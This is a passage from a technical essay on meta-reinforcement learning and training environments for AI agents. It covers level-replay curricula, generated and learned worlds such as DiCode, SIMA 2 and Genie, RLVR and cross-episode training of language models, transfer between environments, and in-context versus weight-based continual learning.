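The probability of replaying level $i$ is

$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

The level with the highest estimated regret has rank 1. $c$ is the current episode number, and $C_i$ is the episode in which the agent last played level $i$. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method favours top-ranked levels, and $\rho$ is the share of the probability that depends on waiting time. Suppose the store holds three levels, ranked 1, 2 and 3, which the agent last played 10, 20 and 70 episodes ago. With $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, their chances of being chosen are about 50%, 27% and 23%. The waiting term ensures that old estimates are eventually rechecked.

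The estimates can be poor. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) cites a finding by Rutherford and others that two common estimates correlate badly with learnability. A level that an agent solves with probability $p$ has learnability $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Selecting levels directly for learnability often worked better.

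Even exact regret can be a poor guide to which levels to train on. Suppose a prize worth 1 point is behind one of two identical doors, the wrong door loses the agent 1 point, and the agent gets one try. With no clue to the right door, the agent averages 0, while the best policy for that particular level gets 1, so the agent has a regret of 1 that training can't remove. A curriculum that always picks the level with the highest regret will keep choosing the doors over a maze where the regret is 0.7 but could fall to zero. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls this regret stagnation and proposes a method that avoids it. Scoring only the last attempt at each task, as AdA's developers did, reduces a similar problem.

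Random search also becomes less effective as the space of possible levels grows, because a random level is less likely to suit a skilled agent. One response is to make small changes to levels that have already proved useful. But neither selecting levels nor changing them can go beyond what the generator can express.

### Inventing tasks without end

Some researchers want the generator to produce new challenges indefinitely. POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, paired agents with two-dimensional obstacle courses for a two-legged walker. It made altered copies of the courses, kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard, and regularly tested agents on each other's courses. Some agents learned to cross courses that defeated agents trained on them directly, because skills learned on another course had helped. But POET built its courses only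 from features such as gaps, stumps and rough ground, so it could vary these obstacles but not invent new kinds.

In the same year, Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would learn a network's design and learning algorithm and also generate its training environments. This is meta-RL with an outer loop that builds its own task distribution. DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) recounts in *SIMA 2* that Clune suggested searching a "Darwin-complete" space, one that includes every type of environment.

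Such a space solves the locked-door problem but makes the search much harder. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that most random programs produced dull output. Most random environments would presumably be just as dull, so something has to steer the search towards environments worth learning.

Language models are the newest candidate source of environments. OMNI-EPIC, a 2025 system by Maxence Faldor and others, uses them to propose interesting tasks and write the code for the world and the reward. According to Mitsides and colleagues, it can produce new, learnable environments, but it treats each as a separate challenge and doesn't arrange them into a progression.

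Their system, DiCode, is meant to build that progression for Craftax, a survival and exploration game with a randomly generated world. DiCode picks a level that the agent solves at least half the time, provided the agent solves each variant already made from it less than a quarter of the time. A language model reads that level's description and the agent's success rates, describes a new level in words, and then writes the code for it. The code can change the terrain, the agent's starting equipment, the combat formulas and the conditions for reaching new areas. A short trial run filters out code that crashes. The agent spends 20% of its training on the ordinary game and the rest on generated levels.

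DiCode's average score on Craftax was 17% higher than the best rival method's. It also won some late-game fights that earlier methods never won. Without being told to, the language model used some teaching techniques, such as removing resources once the agent no longer needed the help. Stronger language models produced better curricula, so this source of environments should improve as the models do.

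Craftax gives frequent small rewards for things like eating and collecting wood, and the agent pursued these instead of the generated level's goal. The language model then couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels whose goal the agent wasn't pursuing. The researchers fixed this by adding a large bonus for completing the goal. Inventing a task therefore includes designing a reward that makes the agent practise the intended skill.

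DiCode runs all its levels on the existing Craftax engine, which guarantees consistent rules but limits what the language model can create. It is designed to master one game, so the 17% gain shows that well-chosen practice helps but provides little evidence about transfer to other kinds of world.

SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent built on the company's Gemini language model, shows how much an agent can learn from invented tasks in an unfamiliar game. It plays 3D video games with a keyboard and mouse, and DeepMind tested it in ASKA, a survival game it had never trained on. One copy of Gemini proposed tasks, another scored video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and the agent then trained on its own scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent initially reached the passing score of 50 on less than a quarter of them. It eventually passed them all, and its average score exceeded that of people with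 several hours' experience of the game. When Gemini proposed the tasks as well as scoring the attempts, the agent learned enough to build a shelter within an hour.

The comparison with people relies on Gemini's scores, which the team calibrated against a small set of human judgements. If Gemini consistently mis-scores some kind of attempt, training will reinforce the mistake. The result also shows that an agent can train itself in a new game by changing its weights, which is slower than the in-context adaptation RL² aims for.

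### Learned worlds as training grounds

A learned world model can serve as an environment without an engine. It is a neural network that, once trained on enough recordings, predicts what the agent will see next from its recent observations and its action.

Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, tried this on seven Procgen games. For each game, they recorded a million steps of expert, mediocre and random agents playing 200 levels. They trained one network to generate the next image and another to predict rewards and when an episode would end. A new agent then trained entirely on these networks' predictions, in imagined episodes of 5 to 22 steps that began from recorded images. The Prioritized Level Replay algorithm chose each episode's starting point and length.

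On unseen levels of the real games, the agent trained on selected episodes in the world model averaged 5.0 across the seven games. An agent that only imitated the recordings averaged 3.9, and one that trained in the world model with random starting points and lengths averaged 4.0. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from choosing what to practise, and the world model by itself added very little. The test levels were new, but they came from games the world model had already learned, and Güzel and colleagues say that the quality of the imagined episodes depends on the diversity of the recordings.

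DeepMind's Genie models are much broader. Genie 3, from 2025, generates an explorable 3D world from a written description. *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk, promises an "unlimited curriculum" for training agents. In an early test, the SIMA team trained SIMA 2 on tasks in generated urban worlds, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it on tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks.

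This is better evidence of transfer than a test on new levels of the same game, because the scenes looked entirely different. But both settings had the same controls and mostly involved finding and reaching things, so the agent was improving at a skill it already had.

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced Genie 4 on 27 October. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists training agents as a future application. It also lists three limitations: objects can drift or change over time, sessions last only a few minutes, and interactions between several independent agents are hard to simulate.

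Drift is a particular problem for meta-RL. Two minutes is long enough for three to twelve of AdA's attempts, which lasted 10 to 40 seconds each, but AdA could learn from a failed attempt only because the hidden rules were exactly the same in the next one. If a yellow sphere and a black cube made a purple cube only some of the time, because the simulator had drifted, there would be no rule to discover. An outer loop would then train the agent not to rely on its own experiments. A program with fixed rules doesn't have this problem, so Zhang and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, because code can guarantee the rules while learned models supply varied content.

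### Are environments now the bottleneck?

In 2020, some people were sceptical of Ngo's suggestion that environments might limit progress, because they thought algorithms and computation were scarcer. Zhang and colleagues revived the claim in May 2026. They argue that the bottleneck has shifted from model capacity to the supply of experience, and that agents need many worlds with different rules because their performance often collapses when the rules change.

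Their formal argument compares an agent's expected score in its training world, $V(E_0)$, with its scores in other worlds:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{E \sim p(E)}\left[\,\left|V(E) - V(E_0)\right|\,\right]$$

If different rules affect the score, $\Delta$ can be greater than zero, so training for more goals in one world doesn't generally optimise performance across worlds. This is correct but almost true by definition. It doesn't show how quickly extra worlds improve performance in new ones, or whether a better learning algorithm would achieve the same improvement with fewer worlds. The paper argues a position and reports no experiment comparing the two.

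The experiments suggest that environments are one bottleneck among several. DiCode improved an agent mainly by giving it more suitable levels. But a plain recurrent network failed to adapt on the same XLand tasks from which AdA's Transformer learned, and AdA itself failed to learn to push objects with a tool, even after fine-tuning on tasks that included this one.

Zhang and colleagues discuss several objections, including that a few carefully designed environments may be more useful than many generated ones, and that agents may overfit to the quirks of synthetic worlds. Another objection is that the real limit is the agent's learning machinery. They reply that researchers would still need controlled changes to the environments' rules to develop and test better machinery. This is a good reason to build more environments, but it does not rule out that the learning machinery is the bottleneck.

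Reliable scoring may be scarcer than environments. Genie can generate a kitchen on request, but reinforcement learning also requires a way to score whether the agent cooked a decent meal. Researchers often use goals like holding a purple sphere, partly because a program can check them. SIMA 2's tasks needed another neural network as the judge. Laboratories already train language models in thousands of environments, but mostly on tasks with checkable outcomes, which leaves out much of what people learn to do.

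### Can a generator add structure that nobody put in?

An agent can learn more from generated environments than the generator's makers knew, in the sense that even a small set of rules can have consequences they never foresaw, which the agent can discover with enough practice. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet DeepMind's AlphaGo found strategies that human players had missed.

However, the consequences all follow from the rules, so no amount of Go teaches an agent about friction or promises. A generator with random inputs can produce endless levels, but the distribution of those levels is no more complex than the generator's code. If the code is short, a learner can in principle work out the rules completely, though it may still have much to learn about playing well.

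A generator that can produce the necessary structure may still do so too rarely, as XLand did with tasks that required a tool. Li and Teng's result suggests that giving such tasks a fixed share of the training could help, but a person or program must first recognise that they matter.

A language model can help design training environments because it was trained on text about many human activities. It can suggest tools, locks, recipes and trade even if the engine's designers never thought of them. Its suggestions reflect what people write about, which limits human-level generality less than it limits unlimited invention, because human-level generality only requires the tasks people can learn. The more serious gaps are in skills that people rarely describe in enough detail to turn into code, such as judging by feel whether a screw is about to strip.

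A model trained on video can fill only some of these gaps. In the building where the lights and the heating always come on together, recordings don't show which one triggers the other, or whether a hidden timer controls both. A world model trained on those recordings will still generate a picture when an agent disconnects the simulated lights, and the agent will learn from that picture even if it is wrong. Recordings from other buildings or general knowledge of wiring might settle the question. Otherwise somebody has to disconnect the lights in the real building and see what happens.

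Real experiments like this can correct a generator and add new structure to it, but they are slow and sometimes expensive. The big world hypothesis holds that the world will always be far more complex than any agent in it. If that is right, experiments will never make the generator complete, so a practical generator would have to keep learning from what happens when agents try their skills outside the environments it generates.

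## Are language models trained in thousands of environments already doing this?

Human text is the most varied set of tasks anyone has used to train a network. Today's largest language models learn from text first, which already gives them an inner loop, and then practise acting in environments. This practice makes them better at completing tasks, but it usually doesn't reward them for learning something in one task that helps with the next.

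### Text prediction as meta-learning

A language model trains by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Each document works like a small task, because the model has to infer the document's language, subject and style as it reads. As in the coin-tossing example, there are two loops. The outer loop adjusts the weights across an enormous number of documents, and the inner loop infers what kind of document the current one is.

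Suppose a document contains "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:". A network that picks up the pattern of English words followed by their French translations will predict "chien" and receive only a small penalty. Text is full of lists, tables and worked exercises, each with its own pattern, so training favours weights that let the network pick up a new pattern from a few examples. According to *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, this ability first attracted wide attention with GPT-3, which could follow a few demonstrations in its input.

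Predicting text gives a model much less practice at experimenting, because the model never chooses what to observe. Text describes people trying things out, and a model can imitate them to some extent. But Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, cite evidence that language models don't explore reliably without substantial help.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

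RLVR adds practice at acting. The training program gives the model a checkable problem, such as writing code that must pass hidden tests. The model makes several independent attempts, and each earns a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then scores attempt $k$ out of $K$ by comparing its reward $R_k$ with the average:

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j$$

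Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 and each failure scores −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

RLVR therefore needs tasks of suitable difficulty, as AdA's training did. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B, an open Alibaba model with 8 billion weights, each on coding problems of a single difficulty. Medium problems gave the best balance of learning speed and generalisation. The model learned quickly from easy problems but overfitted to them, and it learned slowly from hard ones because it rarely succeeded. Increasing the number of real coding problems from 25,000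 to 81,000 helped little, and performance still levelled off early.

### The laboratories' bet

The labs are betting that enough reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) will produce a general agent. Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast describes such an agent as able to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Supporters expect more training to overcome the apparent flaws of today's models, just as larger language models solved many separate research problems in language processing.

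Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a reason for this optimism on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that early language models were trained on narrow collections of text, and that generalisation appeared only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the internet. He argued that reinforcement learning should also begin to generalise, because it is now broadening in the same way, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

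One weakness of the analogy is that the text for GPT-2 was already on the internet, whereas somebody has to build each environment and a way to score it. Patel adds that a task must be repeatable as well as checkable, because models learn so slowly in training that they need many attempts from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would block them if they all practised the same purchase on its website. Patel thinks this partly explains why models improved more slowly at using ordinary websites and applications than at coding. Laboratories can build copies of the websites, though in June 2026 this still took a lot of labour. No one can build a faithful, repeatable copy of an election campaign or the founding of a company, so the bet depends on whether what models learn in the environments laboratories can build transfers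 to situations like these.

In the February interview, Patel objected that having to build skills in through environments suggests the models lack a core human learning algorithm. Amodei agreed that there was a puzzle but guessed that it probably wouldn't matter. But in meta-RL, the agent acquires its learning algorithm by practicing in many environments, so needing environments during training isn't a sign that an idea is missing. It would be a bad sign if models trained in thousands of environments still needed a new one for every new skill.

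### How the bet compares with RL²

| | RL² | Typical RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | A model trained on human text |
| Attempts at a task | In sequence, with a shared memory | In parallel, with no shared memory |
| Goal of training | High total reward over all attempts | High reward on each attempt |
| Weights in use | Fixed | Normally fixed |

Both methods train one network on many tasks and then rely on its memory to adapt. They differ mainly in how they treat repeated attempts. When RLVR gives a model eight attempts at a problem, the model can't use what it discovers in one attempt during another. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connect the Dots* that this kind of training teaches a model to solve every task from scratch. It doesn't reward the model for using part of one attempt to find out something that would help with the next.

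However, a single long attempt can contain much of the same learning. A programming agent may run tests, read the error messages, change its code and try again many times before it receives a reward. Training favours agents that learn well from their own mistakes within the task. So RLVR on long tasks trains an inner loop, and the main gap is in carrying lessons from one task to another.

If the laboratories' bet succeeded, it would support the scale view, because text prediction and RLVR had both worked in published experiments by the end of 2026. It would be weaker evidence about meta-RL alone, because human text gives these models knowledge that AdA never had, and success wouldn't show that practice in environments could have supplied that knowledge.

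### Training language models across episodes

Some researchers have trained language models in a way much closer to RL². Jiang and colleagues' method, LaMer, gives a model up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which stays in its input together with the record of the attempt. LaMer also credits each action with rewards from later attempts:

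$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the total reward of a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the number of attempts. The discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ was normally 0.6. With that discount, if the first attempt earns nothing and the second earns 1 point, the actions in the first attempt receive 0.6 credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give them none, even if they had revealed the solution.

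Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on several environments, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes; MineSweeper, which requires deducing where mines are; and Webshop, which simulates online shopping. They compared LaMer with the strongest of four standard reinforcement learning algorithms, using the same number of attempts in training. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts.

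| Environment | Method | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Standard | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Standard | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Standard | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

The standard model gained little from extra attempts, while LaMer improved a great deal. LaMer did worse on the first attempt in two of the environments. These lower scores may reflect the deliberate early exploration that AdA didn't show, and LaMer's more varied attempts fit that explanation. But the scores could also be lower because LaMer's training puts less weight on succeeding the first time.

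LaMer generalised better than standard training to new types of task within a familiar world. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the researchers trained models on four types of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for the model with standard training, and on 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. Surprisingly, LaMer did better when its memory held only reflections than when it also held full records. In MineSweeper, leaving out the records raised success within three attempts from 74.4% to 80.5%.

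Transfer to entirely different games is a harder test. In February 2026, *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* introduced a method called ORBIT. The researchers used it to train Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The models played three episodes of each task and earned a point for each success. ORBIT didn't ask for reflections, so the models could learn only from the transcript. The researchers then tested them on two games that weren't in training: a maze in which the player sees only nearby squares, and Mastermind, in which the player must find a hidden sequence from clues.

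| Qwen3-8B, success in the third episode | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 27% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT had a modest advantage over standard training in the maze and a large one in Mastermind. Mastermind is also much closer to the training games than the maze is, since the player guesses a hidden sequence and gets structured feedback on each guess, as in Wordle. But the standard model had practised Wordle too, and it got worse at Mastermind, so the similarity alone can't explain ORBIT's success. The model trained with ORBIT had learned to use clues from earlier episodes. Each episode of Mastermind allows three guesses and the task stays the same between episodes, so a player that remembers its clues effectively gets nine guesses over three episodes.

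The largest ORBIT model matched GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, on the two test games. Larger models did better, and most of their advantage appeared in the third episode, much as larger versions of AdA gained more from extra attempts. This is good evidence that training on a few games can teach a language model to learn from failure in other games. With two test games and three short episodes, the experiment provides little evidence about learning a complex skill.

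Chen and colleagues object that repeating the same task tests only a limited kind of learning. In their method, the tasks in a sequence differ but share hidden facts about the environment. After each task, the model writes itself a note, and training rewards the note according to how well the model does on later tasks. In one environment, the model must cross a frozen lake using buttons A to D, without knowing which direction each button moves it. Each button keeps the same direction across four different maps. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved the first map 18% of the time and the fourth 28% of the time. Training raised these figures to 45% and 76%. The first map remains hard because the model may fall into a hole before finding out what the buttons do.

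The same model also improved in two environments it hadn't trained on. In one of them, a simulated computer terminal, it scored better overall but no better on later tasks than on earlier ones. Its improvement there didn't come from learning across tasks, probably because the tasks had little in common.

Chen and colleagues then trained a model with 27 billion weights on three harder problems: discovering an equation from data, controlling a noisy system, and finding efficient routes across a grid. On new and longer sequences of these problems, it performed nearly as well as Alibaba's much stronger Qwen3.8-Max. The comparison models had their step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low, which may have lowered their scores. Before this training, the model did worse on the grid problem with its own notes than without them, so a capable model doesn't automatically write itself useful notes.

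Two other groups have obtained gains from training across episodes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) improved search agents by 9.2% to 19.3% over comparison methods on eight benchmarks. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that adapted to opponents they had never met. By the end of 2026, several open experiments had shown that RL² works with language models on a small scale.

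### How far practice in one environment transfers

The laboratories' bet doesn't require explicit training across episodes, but skills do have to transfer between environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this transfer by training Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on one environment at a time and testing them on four others. The five environments were an online shop, questions that require a search engine, crafting in a text version of Minecraft, household chores, and a grid world called BabyAI. The table gives the larger model's gains in points out of 100.

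| Training environment | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| Search questions | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| Crafting | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| Household chores | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI | 21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the larger model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 in the others. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3. Transfer to harder tasks within the same environment was much better. When the larger model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

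The averages hide large differences. Training on search questions raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, because the model had learned to search for key details and pick out relevant information, skills the shop also requires. Training on BabyAI instead cut the score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers concluded that the model had come to depend on the list. It often failed to choose valid actions in environments without one.

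These results count against the idea that training in a single environment produces a general agent. They are weaker evidence against the laboratories' bet, which is to use many environments so that a model can't depend on the quirks of one. But adding environments carelessly doesn't guarantee this. A model trained on crafting and then on BabyAI scored 23.0 in the shop, compared with 38.3 after crafting alone.

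Sancaktar and colleagues tested breadth more directly by keeping the number of problems fixed. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 problems that all asked for a program matching some examples. They trained another on 5,000 of these and 5,000 of each of three other kinds: predicting a program's output, working out which input produced a given output, and finding an input that makes a program fail a test. The copy trained on all four kinds did better on mathematics, which neither copy had trained on. On code, it was slightly less likely to succeed on the first attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

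This is one of the few controlled comparisons between training on more kinds of task and training on more instances of one kind, and more kinds worked better. All four kinds involve short programs, though, so the result isn't evidence of transfer to very different activities. Predicting a program's output also requires step-by-step calculation, as mathematics does, so the improvement in mathematics may come mostly from practising that one kind of task rather than from variety.

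*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of environments more widely. Its system looks up real online services and writes simulated versions of them, with a database and working tools such as hotel booking. It made 85 environments with 842 tools. The researchers trained three small Qwen3 models on 50, 75 or all 85 environments, first by imitation and then with reinforcement learning. Scores on a separate test of tool use rose with each increase in environments. The gain from 75 to 85 was smaller than from 50 to 75, which the researchers interpret as a sign of diminishing returns, perhaps because later environments overlapped with earlier ones.

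The evidence for diminishing returns is weak, because the first step added 25 environments and the second added only 10. Even if every environment helped equally, the first gain would be two and a half times the second. With three points, nobody can tell whether the curve would flatten at 100 environments or keep rising to 10,000.

A comparison of three systems suggests that the number of training environments is a poor measure of progress on its own. Qwen3-8B averaged 29.2 across four benchmarks before this kind of training and 33.4 after training on EnvFactory's 85 environments. It averaged 32.7 after training on 191 environments from *EnvScaler* (2026), and 28.7, slightly worse than before training, with a third system's 526 environments. The systems also differ in their tasks and training methods, so the results don't show that fewer environments are better.

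### Small open models and large private ones

All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and many used 8 billion or fewer. ORBIT's training lasted only 100 updates. Small models may generalise worse. *EnvScaler* suggests that they explore less effectively during reinforcement learning and are more easily misled by noisy rewards, so they learn strategies that transfer poorly. A leading model may therefore show more transfer than the modest amount that Xi and colleagues found.

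The laboratories that train such models publish much less. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reviews reports on five Chinese models and finds that synthetic tasks form the core of their training as agents. None of the developers released those tasks or explained in detail how they made them.

For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek took a version of the model that had learned by imitation and trained it with reinforcement learning only on synthetic agent tasks. The model improved substantially on three separate benchmarks of tool use. This is evidence of transfer in a large model, although the benchmarks test the same broad activity as the training.

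The company's later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes how the company finds new tasks. Employees submit cases in which a model failed, and a program reconstructs the tools, the user's behaviour and the conditions that led to the failure, so that the model can train on them. In effect, people extend the task distribution wherever they find a gap. This is an efficient way to improve a product, but it makes the bet harder for outsiders to judge. When a model handles a new kind of work, it may have generalised, or somebody may have already turned that work into an environment.

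Alibaba's Qwen team describes the reinforcement learning for Qwen3.5 as "scaled across million-agent environments", but the phrase doesn't make clear how many different environments there were. A related model, AgentWorld, learned to simulate environments by predicting how they respond to an agent's actions. According to Qwen, this training carried over to seven tool-use benchmarks, including three in domains the training hadn't covered. If so, learning how environments behave helps a model act in them, as one would expect from the theorem that general agents contain world models.

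Amodei has said that Anthropic sees steady gains across many kinds of reinforcement learning tasks, with performance rising by a similar amount each time training is lengthened by the same factor. That is encouraging for the scale view, but it concerns tasks the model trains on. No leading laboratory has published results showing how performance on unfamiliar kinds of tasks improves as the range of training tasks widens, which supporters of the scale view also need to know.

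Researchers who work with these models report that they generalise. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three of them what could stop AI from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a future in which models excel at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment but never generalise beyond it, but considered it unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. John Schulman, who co-wrote the RL² paper, thought progress might instead keep being limited by whatever each new model was still bad at, including judgement and checking its own work. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart from outside, because in both cases a model does well on familiar tests and disappoints in new kinds of work.

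### Should a model learn to reason before it learns from text?

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, accept that reinforcement learning is essential but argue that AI labs use it too late. Text mostly leaves out the reasoning behind people's conclusions, so a network trained to predict text can rely on surface patterns, and later reinforcement learning may be unable to correct this. They cite DeepMind's work on Go, in which AlphaGo first imitated human players and then improved by reinforcement learning, but AlphaZero, which used reinforcement learning from the start, became stronger.

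AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo in other ways, so Han and colleagues ran their own comparison on a small 9×9 board. One agent used only reinforcement learning. Others first imitated games by 100 top players, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the imitated style. Developers often apply a similar penalty to language models to stop them from drifting into gibberish that earns rewards. The agent that never imitated human games won 66% of its games against an agent with a weak penalty and 92% against one with a strong penalty.

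The result shows that staying close to human examples can hold an agent back, but not that learning from them first does lasting harm. Han and colleagues say that, without the penalty and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could eventually play equally well.

Their test with a language model has a similar limit. The model had already learned from text, so the experiment didn't test starting without that training. They asked the model, which had 1.5 billion weights, to identify vectors at right angles to each other. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%. When the model learned to copy correct answers before reinforcement learning, its final accuracy on new questions was only 80%, although it got every training question right. Copying bare answers had taught it to skip the intermediate steps.

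Starting from nothing also makes correct answers extremely hard to find by chance. Language models choose from roughly 40,000 tokens, so a random network has about one chance in $10^{46}$ of writing a particular ten-token answer. Han and colleagues propose starting with synthetic tasks that use far fewer symbols. With ten symbols, the chance is one in $10^{10}$, and the network could easily find shorter answers. Once the network had learned general habits of reasoning, trainers would gradually introduce larger vocabularies and finally natural language. A separate memory would hold its knowledge, so that it could apply the same reasoning to new subjects.

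AdA is some evidence for the first part of this plan, since it learned to adapt to new tasks without any text. The move from synthetic tasks to language is more doubtful. Han and colleagues note that practice with code helps language models reason, but those models learned from code by predicting it. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that synthetic tasks may leave out reasoning that real situations require. If general learners need to start this way, a method for making the transfer work would be a missing idea.

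Reinforcement learning has improved models first trained on text enough for them to complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks. Any limit imposed by their early training is therefore higher than Han and colleagues' small experiments might suggest. It could still matter for skills that people rarely write about, where text gives a model little to imitate and the model has to discover most of the skill through reinforcement learning.

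## Can learning within a context window replace lasting learning?

An agent built like RL² loses what it has learned about a task when its memory resets, and language models normally start each session afresh too. People can retain much of what they learn for years and use it to learn more easily later, which researchers call continual learning. Supporters of the scale view can reply that AI systems won't need continual learning if their context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, becomes large enough.

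### Where the experience goes

A Transformer stores a set of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it reads, and it searches all of them to produce each new token. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) explain in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* that this gives nearly perfect recall, but that the work per token grows in proportion to the length of the text. The keys and values are also lost when the session ends. Many systems therefore have the model write notes for its next session, but anything it leaves out of the notes is lost, and it has to reread them every time.

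Training on the experience changes the weights instead, so running the model takes the same amount of computation however much it has learned. The weights can't hold every experience separately, so training keeps what the experiences have in common and drops much of the detail. But tasks share weights, and if one task needs a weight to be 2 and the next needs it to be 3, training on the second undoes the first unless the trainer keeps mixing in examples of both. This loss of earlier skills is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is one reason developers freeze a model's weights before release. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares the frozen model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

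Recent definitions of continual learning include learning stored outside a model's weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts an agent as a continual learner if it uses experience to update its weights, the state that its harness (the software around the model) keeps for it, or both. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) likewise treats where learning accumulates as an open choice. By these definitions, a model that keeps notes already learns continually, so the question is how much it can learn that way.

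### The case for context

The Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job presents the optimists' case that a context window could perhaps hold a new employee's first six months of experience. People often say that new employees aren't worth their salary during those months, which suggests that lasting learning is essential, but it may not be if that experience fits in the context window.

Holding six months of an employee's work in context would take roughly 10 million tokens, assuming the employee takes in 10,000 tokens of text and speech an hour for about 1,000 hours. That is about ten times the 1 million tokens that Tandon and colleagues give as an example of a very long context. Summaries could close some of the gap, since nobody needs to remember every email word for word, but video would widen it because it fills a context window much faster than text.

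Experiments show that context is a strong way to learn. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested leading models on sequences of related problems in six fields. In one, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names, and scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it makes. They measured learning by comparing each system with a copy that started afresh on every problem:

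$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{experienced}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

Here $r$ is the average reward, and $r_{\text{max}}$ is the highest possible average. The best system kept the whole history in Claude Sonnet 4.6's context and had a gain of 25.4%. When the same model kept notes instead, the gain was 18.2%. A more elaborate memory system, which maintained a playbook of lessons, cost the most to run and had a gain of only 8.6%.

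The simplest use of context beat systems designed for memory, but it achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. The models often failed to correct early mistakes. In the database task, for example, the tables change halfway through, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, so the scores may be out of date.

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) directly compared learning in context with learning in weights. They gave Qwen3.5-9B four series of related tasks, such as fixing bugs in one software project, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. They used GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, for learning in weights. The table gives average success rates.

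| | No past attempts in context | Past attempts in context (best version) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Weights updated with GRPO | 37.0% | 51.6% |

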